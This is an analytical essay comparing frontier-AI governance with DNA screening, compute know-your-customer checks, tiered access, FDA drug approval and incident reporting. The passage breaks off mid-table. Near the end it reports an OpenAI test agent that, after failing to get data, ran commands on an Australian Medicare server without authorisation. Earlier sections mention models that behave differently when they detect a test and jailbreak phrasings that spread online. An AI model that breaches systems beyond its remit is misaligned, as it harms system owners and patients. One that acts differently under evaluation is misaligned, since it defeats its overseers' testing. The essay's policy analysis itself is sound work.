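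Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries more about short fragments, which a buyer could order from several companies and join together. Short fragments are harder to recognise, and no single company sees the whole set. Work has begun on a clearinghouse where companies could compare suspicious orders. Some software can already check pieces of 30 bases, so the 50-base limit is partly a choice about cost and false alarms. Screening software has also been tested with AI-designed sequences, and its developers have updated it.

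Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the benefit of screening is hard to demonstrate. A British cost-benefit analysis estimated the benefit at £3.50 for every £1 spent, but any such estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely an engineered pandemic is. Gronvall supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, partly because people can alter microbes without ordering any synthetic DNA.

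### Customer checks for large training runs

Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers in a similar way. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme based chiefly on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who really owns an account, examine risky clients more closely and report suspicious ones. Cloud companies would make similar checks on customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. They would also keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government could tell them to stop serving a customer.

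Egan and Heim see an advantage in their scheme over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how many chips a customer uses and end the rental at any time, while a seller cannot easily take back a chip. The scheme would also close a gap in American export controls, which restrict the shipment of advanced chips to China but were not written to cover Chinese companies that rent the same chips in another country.

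President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would not have covered American customers. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025 the department instead issued guidance telling cloud companies to look for warning signs in customers with links to China. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

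Checks would add little to the cost of these deals. Renting 32,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $138 million, so even a $10,000 background check would add less than 0.01 per cent. A cloud company would normally want to know who was spending that much anyway. The threshold also keeps the number of reports small, whereas American banks file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can follow up.

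A cloud company doesn't know what its customer is computing. It can see how many chips are working, for how long, and how much data passes between them. From these patterns it may be able to tell training from answering users' questions, but not whether the model is learning chemistry or customer service. Belfield describes a proposed check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the check protects the customer's secrets but can't show whether the computation is dangerous.

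A cloud company learns much less from a request to rent a cluster than a DNA supplier learns from an order. Compute thresholds partly make up for this, though they become less effective as training costs fall. Customers can also split a training run among several cloud companies, just as DNA buyers can split an order among suppliers. The biggest developers would largely escape these checks, since Google, for example, trains on its own chips and would have to inspect itself. Customer checks are more useful against a sanctioned company or an unknown newcomer than for overseeing the leading laboratories.

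### Tiered access to models

A company that hosts a model sees its customers' requests, so its position is closer to a DNA provider's. It can check who the customer is, screen each request and the model's response, and close an account. It can also offer different versions of the model to different customers.

In 2026, two cybersecurity programmes gave selected users access to AI models that the public could not use. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected companies and maintainers of important software used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders a model with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work than the public version, which refuses advanced requests.

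The user's identity matters more for requests to AI models than for most DNA orders. A piece of smallpox DNA is unusual enough to raise questions whoever orders it. But someone who wants to fix a flaw in a program begins with the same request as someone who wants to exploit it, so a filter that blocks attackers also blocks defenders. Giving approved users more access than the public is a sensible way to deal with this.

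It also gives a private company a lot of power over who can defend themselves. A large bank can prove its legitimacy easily, while an independent researcher in Nigeria or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may struggle. DNA providers have a similar bias towards known institutions. The IFP guide suggests a shared credential that would let a biologist prove their legitimacy once for both DNA companies and AI platforms. This would reduce paperwork, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and a thief could use a stolen credential with many providers.

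Just as a buyer can split a DNA order among suppliers, a user of hosted models can break a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions and put them to several companies. Each company would see only part of the task, and AI companies have no general clearinghouse for comparing information about suspicious users.

Despite these problems, access checks fit hosted models fairly well, because users have to send every request to the host, which can refuse further requests if it notices misuse. The host can also withdraw a model from everyone, as the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed.

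| | DNA order | Rented cluster | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier sees | The sequence and the customer | The customer and the amount of computing | The customer, the requests and the answers | At most, who downloaded the file |
| What happens next time | The customer needs a new order, unless they can copy the DNA themselves | The customer needs to keep renting | Every use goes through the host | Nobody needs the developer again |
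| Can the supplier stop later use? | It can refuse further orders | Yes, but not use of a model the customer has already taken away | Yes | No |

### Open-weight models

Developers cannot screen who gets an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can pass on the file. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's refusals. The closest equivalent in biology is a benchtop DNA synthesiser that needs no authorisation, but it still needs a supply of chemicals and cannot copy itself. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, which a user may have to rent, but renting a single server is so common that no sensible threshold would flag it.

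How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests used, since developers can prepare for well-known public ones. Neither figure measures dangerous abilities specifically.

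If the lag is between three and eight months, restricting a hosted model keeps an ability away from the public for roughly that long. That time can be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders may be able to fix the worst flaws within months. It is much less valuable in biology, where even with the fastest vaccine rollout in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage against Covid-19.

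Supporters of open weights reply that developers can make the models safer before releasing them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then knew little about the subject, and a good deal of further training didn't restore the knowledge. Removing the data is a better safeguard than teaching a model to refuse. But it doesn't stop the model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, and it depends on every developer of capable open-weight models choosing to do it. Supporters also argue that open weights let outsiders study a model and let small organisations defend themselves without a large company's approval. These are real benefits, and tiered access provides them only to the people a company selects.

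In biology, screening DNA orders may limit harm from open-weight models more than any control on the models themselves. A person who gets dangerous advice from a model on their own computer still needs physical material, and a DNA provider can refuse to supply it. Vermeer found that effective governance has usually focused on physical assets, because information is far harder to control. Cyberattacks have no similar checkpoint, because the attacker needs only a computer and a connection to the victim. Once a capable open-weight model is available, the remaining protection is mostly the victim's own security.

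## Drug approval before sale and approval of frontier models

Unlike checks on customers, drug law regulates the product itself. In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has accepted evidence that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Several proposals would apply a similar rule to frontier models. These proposals depend on reliable tests before release, which drug regulators took decades to develop for medicines.

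### Two drug disasters

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, to make a liquid that children could swallow. The company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The solvent was a chemical relative of antifreeze, and 105 patients died, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. No law required a safety test. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the mixture contained none.

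The 1938 law required evidence of safety, but it let companies start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Each time the company sent more material, she asked for better data, which restarted the 60 days. According to the FDA, she was still refusing about a year later when researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

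Meanwhile, the company had given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) counts 17 births affected by the drug in the United States.

In 1962 Congress reversed the default and made companies wait for approval before selling a drug. Companies also had to prove that the drug worked, using well-controlled studies of people who had given informed consent, and to report serious side effects after release. The FDA got 180 days to decide instead of 60.

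The drafters of an AI law would also have to decide what happens when the regulator runs out of time. If permission were automatic after 60 days, a small public office would have to find the flaw in a new model faster than the company that built it. The office could ask for more data, as Kelsey did, but the company's lawyers might successfully challenge those requests.

### What a drug company has to show

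A company first tests a promising compound in cells and animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an application with the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans, as the FDA's *Step 3* describes. The FDA has 30 days to object. It also offers advice on trial design, which companies don't have to follow as long as the trial protects participants and meets federal standards.

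The trials get larger as the company learns more. The typical sizes are from PharmaNewsIntel for Phase 1 and from RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* for Phase 3. The last column gives rough historical averages.

| Phase | Typical participants | Main question | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–80, usually healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | About 70% |
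| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Does it beat a placebo or the usual treatment, and what side effects appear? | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only about 6 per cent of drugs that enter trials reach patients. Phase 3 trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or the comparison, and neither patients nor doctors know who received which.

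The company then submits a dossier, which can exceed 100,000 pages, with the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA statisticians rerun many of the company's analyses using data on individual patients. The agency aims to decide within 6 to 10 months, and it approves the drug for a stated use, such as high blood pressure in adults. Approved drugs can still be dangerous. The FDA allows chemotherapy, which makes people very ill, because untreated cancer is worse.

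The company pays for the trials and bears the burden of proof throughout. The FDA doesn't have to show that a drug is harmful. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company can't sell the drug.

### Proposals for an AI regulator

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep the riskiest algorithms off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe and effective. He thought complex drugs resembled algorithms whose workings nobody could fully explain. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman cited the IAEA, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, similarly asked for a regulator to weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Altman asked for an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence.

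The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied the FDA's procedures in detail in its report *Safe before sale*. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote the report, discussed it in *An FDA for AI?*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). They want the regulator to work with developers from the start, have wide access to information and examine riskier or more novel models more strictly. Dunlop's main complaint was that the British government's AI Safety Institute had arranged early access to models but then had to find the dangers itself. He wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that their models were safe.

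The AI Now Institute, which favours tougher regulation of technology companies, sees the same attraction but is more wary. It warns of "check-box certification" and of the industry coming to control the agency. A new agency could also distract from laws that existing regulators can enforce. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose licensing and think it would cause technological stagnation.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) gives the most detailed plan. It borrows mostly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft, and has two main approval gates, before training and before deployment. A developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. In its application, the developer would describe the model, predict the model's abilities at several points during training, and set out safety measures and the security of the data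 centre. The regulator could pause the run if the model became far more capable than predicted.

While the model was being trained, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements for deployment and a test for each one. The developer would then run the tests. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without announcing which. Approval would cover a particular kind of deployment, so approval to offer a model through a website would not allow the developer to publish its weights.

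Doing this planning during training would save time. Drug companies can do less of this because the design of each trial depends on the results of the previous one. Requiring approval before training is also a sensible addition. It resembles requiring permission to test a drug in humans, since in both cases the danger begins well before sale.

The aviation rules that Salvador copies are extremely specific. One requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody can yet write an equally specific rule that an AI model must not help an amateur make a weapon, and Salvador lists this as one of the plan's main unsolved problems.

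Salvador also cites the FAA's safety record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing. Late in development, Boeing had made a flight-control program more powerful without ensuring that the FAA fully reassessed it. AI developers change their software much more often than Boeing does.

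Congress has not enacted any of these plans, though a 2026 executive order addressed the review of frontier models before release.

### Why the veto matters

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with the power to veto some or all of a firm's next steps based on the results. Many rules have only one of these elements. For example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI required some developers to report test results but gave nobody the power to stop a model because of them.

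The regulator's power to block a drug's sale improves testing. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would have wanted for itself, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods. The firm also has to protect its reputation with the regulator, because drug companies earn most from their newest products and will need approval again. AI developers are in much the same position, since customers move quickly to the latest model.

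The FDA's power to refuse approval seems to be a major reason companies complete their studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The companies had promised 85 further studies but no longer needed the results to sell the drugs, and five years later they had completed 26.

Carpenter and Ezell then discuss the other conditions such a system needs to work, which they group under scope, observability and enforceability. They find that medicine meets these conditions fairly well, partly because the FDA has spent a century helping to create them. They do not claim that AI could never meet them.

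### What counts as a new model

Drug approval mainly covers the molecule, which stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. This also lets regulators combine evidence from thousands of patients who took the same pill in different hospitals.

Developers can change a model at any time by fine-tuning it or giving it a new tool. If every change required a new application, a developer that updated its product weekly would overwhelm the regulator with applications, but if none did, a company could get a cautious version approved and sell something quite different six months later. Salvador would require a developer that fine-tuned a model during the review to repeat a large sample of the tests the model had already passed.

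The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan describing which changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, those changes need no further approval. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates. This approach would work less well for changes that customers make, because the original developer may not know about them and the customer may lack the skill or access to test the result.

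Drug approval also relies on doctors and pharmacists outside the agency, who need licences to prescribe and dispense drugs. A dangerous drug can therefore be useful under their supervision. Frontier models mostly reach users directly, without a licensed professional in between.

A deeper mismatch is that the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefit for a particular disease. A frontier model has thousands of uses, from homework to chemistry, and a regulator could not measure the benefit of each. It would probably ignore most of the benefits and check only whether certain severe risks were low enough. This job would be narrower than the FDA's and would give the regulator little reason ever to accept a risk.

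### Harms that nobody can put a number on

Observability covers whether the regulator can measure the risk and whether it can see the tests. Drug reviewers know where to look for most harms. For example, many medicines strain the liver, so trials routinely include blood tests for liver damage, and there are good statistics on how often mild damage becomes serious.

People can describe some AI risks but have no sound way to give them a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Other risks may involve events that no one has thought of. Tests tend to cover disasters that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

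No model would ever pass if regulators based their decisions on the worst outcome they could imagine. Carpenter and Ezell reject that approach too. They would at least have regulators consider how people would respond to a disaster as it unfolded.

Drug trials hide who has received the real drug because people's expectations can affect the results. AI evaluators would like to hide the test from the model because it may behave differently if it detects one, a concern Carpenter and Ezell raised in 2024 on the basis of early research. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or study a model's internal computations instead of relying on its answers. Both approaches help, but neither has been validated over decades, as liver tests have.

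Drug regulators, like AI evaluators, use indirect measures. It can take years to learn whether a drug helps patients live longer, so the FDA often accepts an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour. These signs can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients the drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. In a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Most AI capability evaluations are indirect in the same way. One might test whether a model can answer questions about virology, for example, and people must then infer whether it would help someone make a virus.

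### Developers who never apply

An approval rule is hard to enforce if firms can avoid the regulator. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell widely because insurers won't pay for them and doctors who prescribe them risk their careers. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that cloud companies would probably notice. But falling training costs may bring in smaller developers, and a developer can move to a country with weaker rules.

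Competition between countries doesn't always weaken regulation. European countries once had laxer drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard. Stein told Hendrix that countries such as India also raised their standards so that richer countries would accept their approvals. A large market can therefore lead other countries to adopt its rules, provided that foreign developers want to sell there. A developer that gives its model weights away has less to lose from being shut out of that market.

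The more serious gap is in what approved companies do internally. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine until it can sell it, so requiring approval before sale controls almost everything the company wants to do with the medicine. An AI company can use an unreleased model immediately to write its software or develop the next model. The Hugging Face break-in involved no customer, so a rule copied directly from drug law would not have applied. Salvador's plan to require approval before training would have applied, although it lists secret internal deployment among its main enforcement problems.

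### Thirty thousand clean answers

Suppose that a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer needs enough trials for this chance to fall to 5 per cent when *p* is 1 in 10,000:

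*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956*

So it needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. In general, the number is about 3 divided by the rate.

A Phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients on the drug can rule out only side effects that would affect more than about 1 patient in 1,000. The FDA accepts this limit because it continues to monitor side effects after approval.

Numbers are not the problem for AI, since a developer can put 30,000 questions to a model in an afternoon. But the questions have to be independent. Suppose that the testers wrote 300 different requests and had a program rephrase each one 100 times. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a sample is worth with the formula

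*effective number = 30,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × r)*

where *r* is the correlation between versions of the same request. It is 0 if the versions have nothing to do with each other, and 1 if the model always treats them alike.

| Correlation | Effective number of trials | Failure rate that a clean result roughly rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 1 in 200 |
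| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a modest correlation between test requests removes most of the evidence they provide. Testers can reduce the correlation by writing more varied requests, but this takes skilled people much longer than an afternoon.

Deliberate misuse causes a bigger problem, because the people misusing a model look for its failures. Suppose an odd phrasing always defeats a model's safeguards, but a tester would hit on it only once in 100 million tries. The model would almost certainly pass 30,000 tests. If someone then found the phrasing and posted it online, the next 10,000 people to use it would all succeed. The test result would be accurate for the prompts testers tried, but it would be almost no guide to the failure rate among users who share what works. Drug side effects don't spread this way, because one patient's bad reaction doesn't make the same reaction more likely in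 others.

Some evaluators therefore give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and access and record how long they take to break the safeguards, rather than estimating a failure rate. This is closer to testing a safe than a drug, and I think it is the better approach for misuse. It doesn't show what an attacker could do with the model's answers.

### A trial with laboratory novices

The most direct way to find out what people can do with a model is to give them one and observe the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a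 virus of a type used in gene therapy.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

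Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

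These results are less alarming than those of Anthropic's planning exercise with Claude Opus 4, which was one of the models in the trial. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not tell that they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

The trial does not rule out that AI gives novices dangerous help. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating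 their result as a worst-case estimate. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, though a more practised user surely would have.

The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026, because all three companies had released stronger ones. Most of the tested models were available when the trial began in June 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before it ended. Drugs don't have this problem, because the molecule doesn't change after the trial.

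A regulator could not make every frontier model wait for such a trial. It could instead run large trials continuously, always using the newest model available, to learn which quick tests predict whether a model really helps novices in the laboratory. This would be much like checking whether tumour shrinkage predicts longer survival. If a benchmark score doubled and novices still failed, the regulator could give that benchmark less weight. If novices started to succeed, it would have a reason to tighten the rules for the next model, but the change would come too late for the model in the trial.

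### The cost of delay

Drug approval also harms patients by keeping useful medicines from them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the American drug market before and after the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. He found little sign that the later drugs were better on average, and estimated that the law cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases.

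Peltzman's figures probably overstate the damage. Introductions of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and they fell in other countries too. Some of the lost drugs would also have been ineffective. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the medicines it had approved only for safety, and it eventually found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. But in 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, and much further in the United States. Stricter regulation probably caused part of the gap.

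Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, became the standard example of a deadly delay in drug approval. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, already used in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA allowed it. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. In 1981 a Norwegian trial showed that a different beta-blocker, timolol, reduced deaths after a heart attack, with 98 deaths among patients on the drug and 152 among those on a placebo, in groups of about 940. The FDA approved timolol for this use later that year.

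Both sides can cite this case. Wardell was right that beta-blockers would save many lives and that waiting was harmful, but the drug he chose was one the FDA was lucky to have kept out. Much of the delay was also the time it took someone to run a convincing trial, and faster FDA review would not have shortened that.

From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews in return. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The same year, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. Both results can be true, because more reviewers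 can save lives overall even if the rush before a deadline leads to some bad decisions.

For AI, the harm from delay depends on whether developers need approval only before release or also before training. Suppose a developer produces a new model every 12 months. If each release waits three months for approval while work on the next model continues, the public gets each model three months late, but progress is as fast as before. If the developer must also wait three months before each training run, and can't use the time well, each model takes 15 months, and the developer produces four models in five years instead of five. People who want to slow AI down may see this as a benefit, but they should argue for it openly rather than present it as a side effect of testing.

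Users would usually lose less from waiting for a model than patients lose from waiting for a drug, because they can keep using the previous model, while some patients have no existing treatment. This is less true if the new model would speed up medical research or help defenders fix security flaws, but a regulator could give those researchers and defenders early access. The FDA already does something similar when it lets seriously ill patients take drugs that are still in trials.

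A review as long as the FDA's could use up the company's entire lead over its rivals. Requiring every competitor in the market to pass the same review would be fairer, but it would still favour foreign developers who could release elsewhere first. Stein and Dunlop pointed Hendrix to an estimate that the European Union's lighter rules would cost developers of the riskiest models less than 2 per cent. That estimate covers compliance but not lost time, which is probably the larger expense for a frontier developer.

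The right amount of caution also varies by product. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how high a chance of approval the FDA should allow for a drug that doesn't work, given the harm of approving it and the harm of rejecting a drug that does work. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. They would have allowed 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had few treatments, but only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

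An AI regulator could adjust its standard in the same way. It could approve a hosted model on weaker evidence and monitor its effects, as long as any harm was likely to build up slowly, because the developer can withdraw the model within hours. It should require much stronger evidence for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release.

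## Monitoring after release: drug side effects and AI incidents

Even a good drug trial misses side effects that are rare, take years to develop or mainly affect people the researchers left out. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, 71 had been withdrawn or had prompted a public safety alert or a new boxed warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. The first of these actions typically came about four years after approval.

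Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that tests cannot fully anticipate how a general-purpose AI model will behave in real use, and that private companies hold most of the information about what happens after release. Drug regulators had the same problem and partly solved it with post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product's harms once people are using it.

### From a report to a warning

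A drug company must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors, pharmacists and patients may also send reports, and nobody has to prove that the drug was responsible. The agency receives roughly two million reports a year. In March 2026 it moved them to a new system because it considered its old ones "outdated and fragmented".

Analysts search the reports for side effects that come up unusually often with one drug. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, or 3 per cent, while only 0.5 per cent of reports about other drugs do. The ratio is

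*0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6,*

which would justify a closer look. It does not mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*, the reports are unverified and cannot show how often a side effect occurs. Most side effects also go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical share was 94 per cent.

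If the evidence supports the suspicion, the FDA can order a new warning on the label, require another study, restrict who may supply the drug or withdraw its approval. Companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug themselves before the FDA withdraws approval. Restrictions on supply allowed thalidomide to return in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

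### The withdrawal of rofecoxib

The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In March 2000, Merck learned the results of a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients, half of whom took rofecoxib and half an older drug, naproxen. The rofecoxib group had fewer serious stomach problems but 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

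Merck attributed the trial's heart attack results to naproxen protecting the heart rather than rofecoxib harming it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. The FDA could not simply order a new label at the time, so it negotiated with Merck until April 2002, when the results were added to the label.

The decisive evidence came from a trial that Merck had started to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group. By September 2004, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month, four and a half years after the first warning. More than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease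 in the United States, though they extrapolated from a much smaller group of patients.

Reports from doctors would probably never have settled the matter. In the second trial, there were about 1.5 events a year for every 100 patients on rofecoxib, compared with 0.78 for every 100 on placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would expect 0.75 events a year instead of 0.39, and would have no reason to blame the drug for one older patient's heart attack. Voluntary reports work best for rare and unusual harms, but detecting an increase in a common harm requires comparing large groups.

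In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and safety studies. It also told the agency to build a system, now called Sentinel, that searches insurance and medical records covering well over 100 million people. AI needs both individual incident reports and searches of large sets of records. A break-in by an AI agent is unusual enough for someone to report, but if chatbots made depression slightly more common, no single user or doctor could tell.

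### Studies that companies do not finish

The FDA often approves a drug on the condition that the company carries out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures for drugs approved in 2008, which show that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments five years later. Newer figures are not much better. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* separates studies that the agency required from those that companies agreed to do voluntarily. The table shows what happened to the studies set in the 2018 fiscal year.

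| Status in September 2024 | Required studies (316) | Agreed studies (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Behind schedule | 24% | 10% |
| Dropped with the FDA's consent, usually as no longer feasible or useful | 20% | 13% |
| On schedule or awaiting the FDA's verdict | 21% | 8% |

Surprisingly, the required studies did worse. They may be harder to do. For example, more than half of the required studies that were off schedule in 2024 were for children's medicines. The two groups also differ too much from the 2008 drugs to show whether compliance has improved. Still, companies failed to submit 13 per cent of the annual progress reports due in 2024, even though these are not hard to write.

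An AI regulator should expect similar delays if it lets a developer release a model now and study its effects later. It would also have less time to wait, because the model would be replaced several times before a six-year study finished.

### Reporting laws for AI

In 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US president, called for an adverse event reporting system for AI. Carpenter and Ezell note that the committee used the FDA's system as one of its reference points. Congress has not created such a system, but California, New York and the European Union have passed their own reporting rules.

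California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office since January 2026. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but a report gives the office no power to change or stop a model.

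New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| FDA, serious and unexpected side effects | 15 days |
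| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The European rules come closest to drug law because the regulator can act on what it learns. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have a track record. They matter because incident reports in healthcare work best when they lead to standard corrective actions,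 as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) points out.

### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case in Australia shows how much these rules would have helped. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. It then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the site's server without a password. It read program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

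Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
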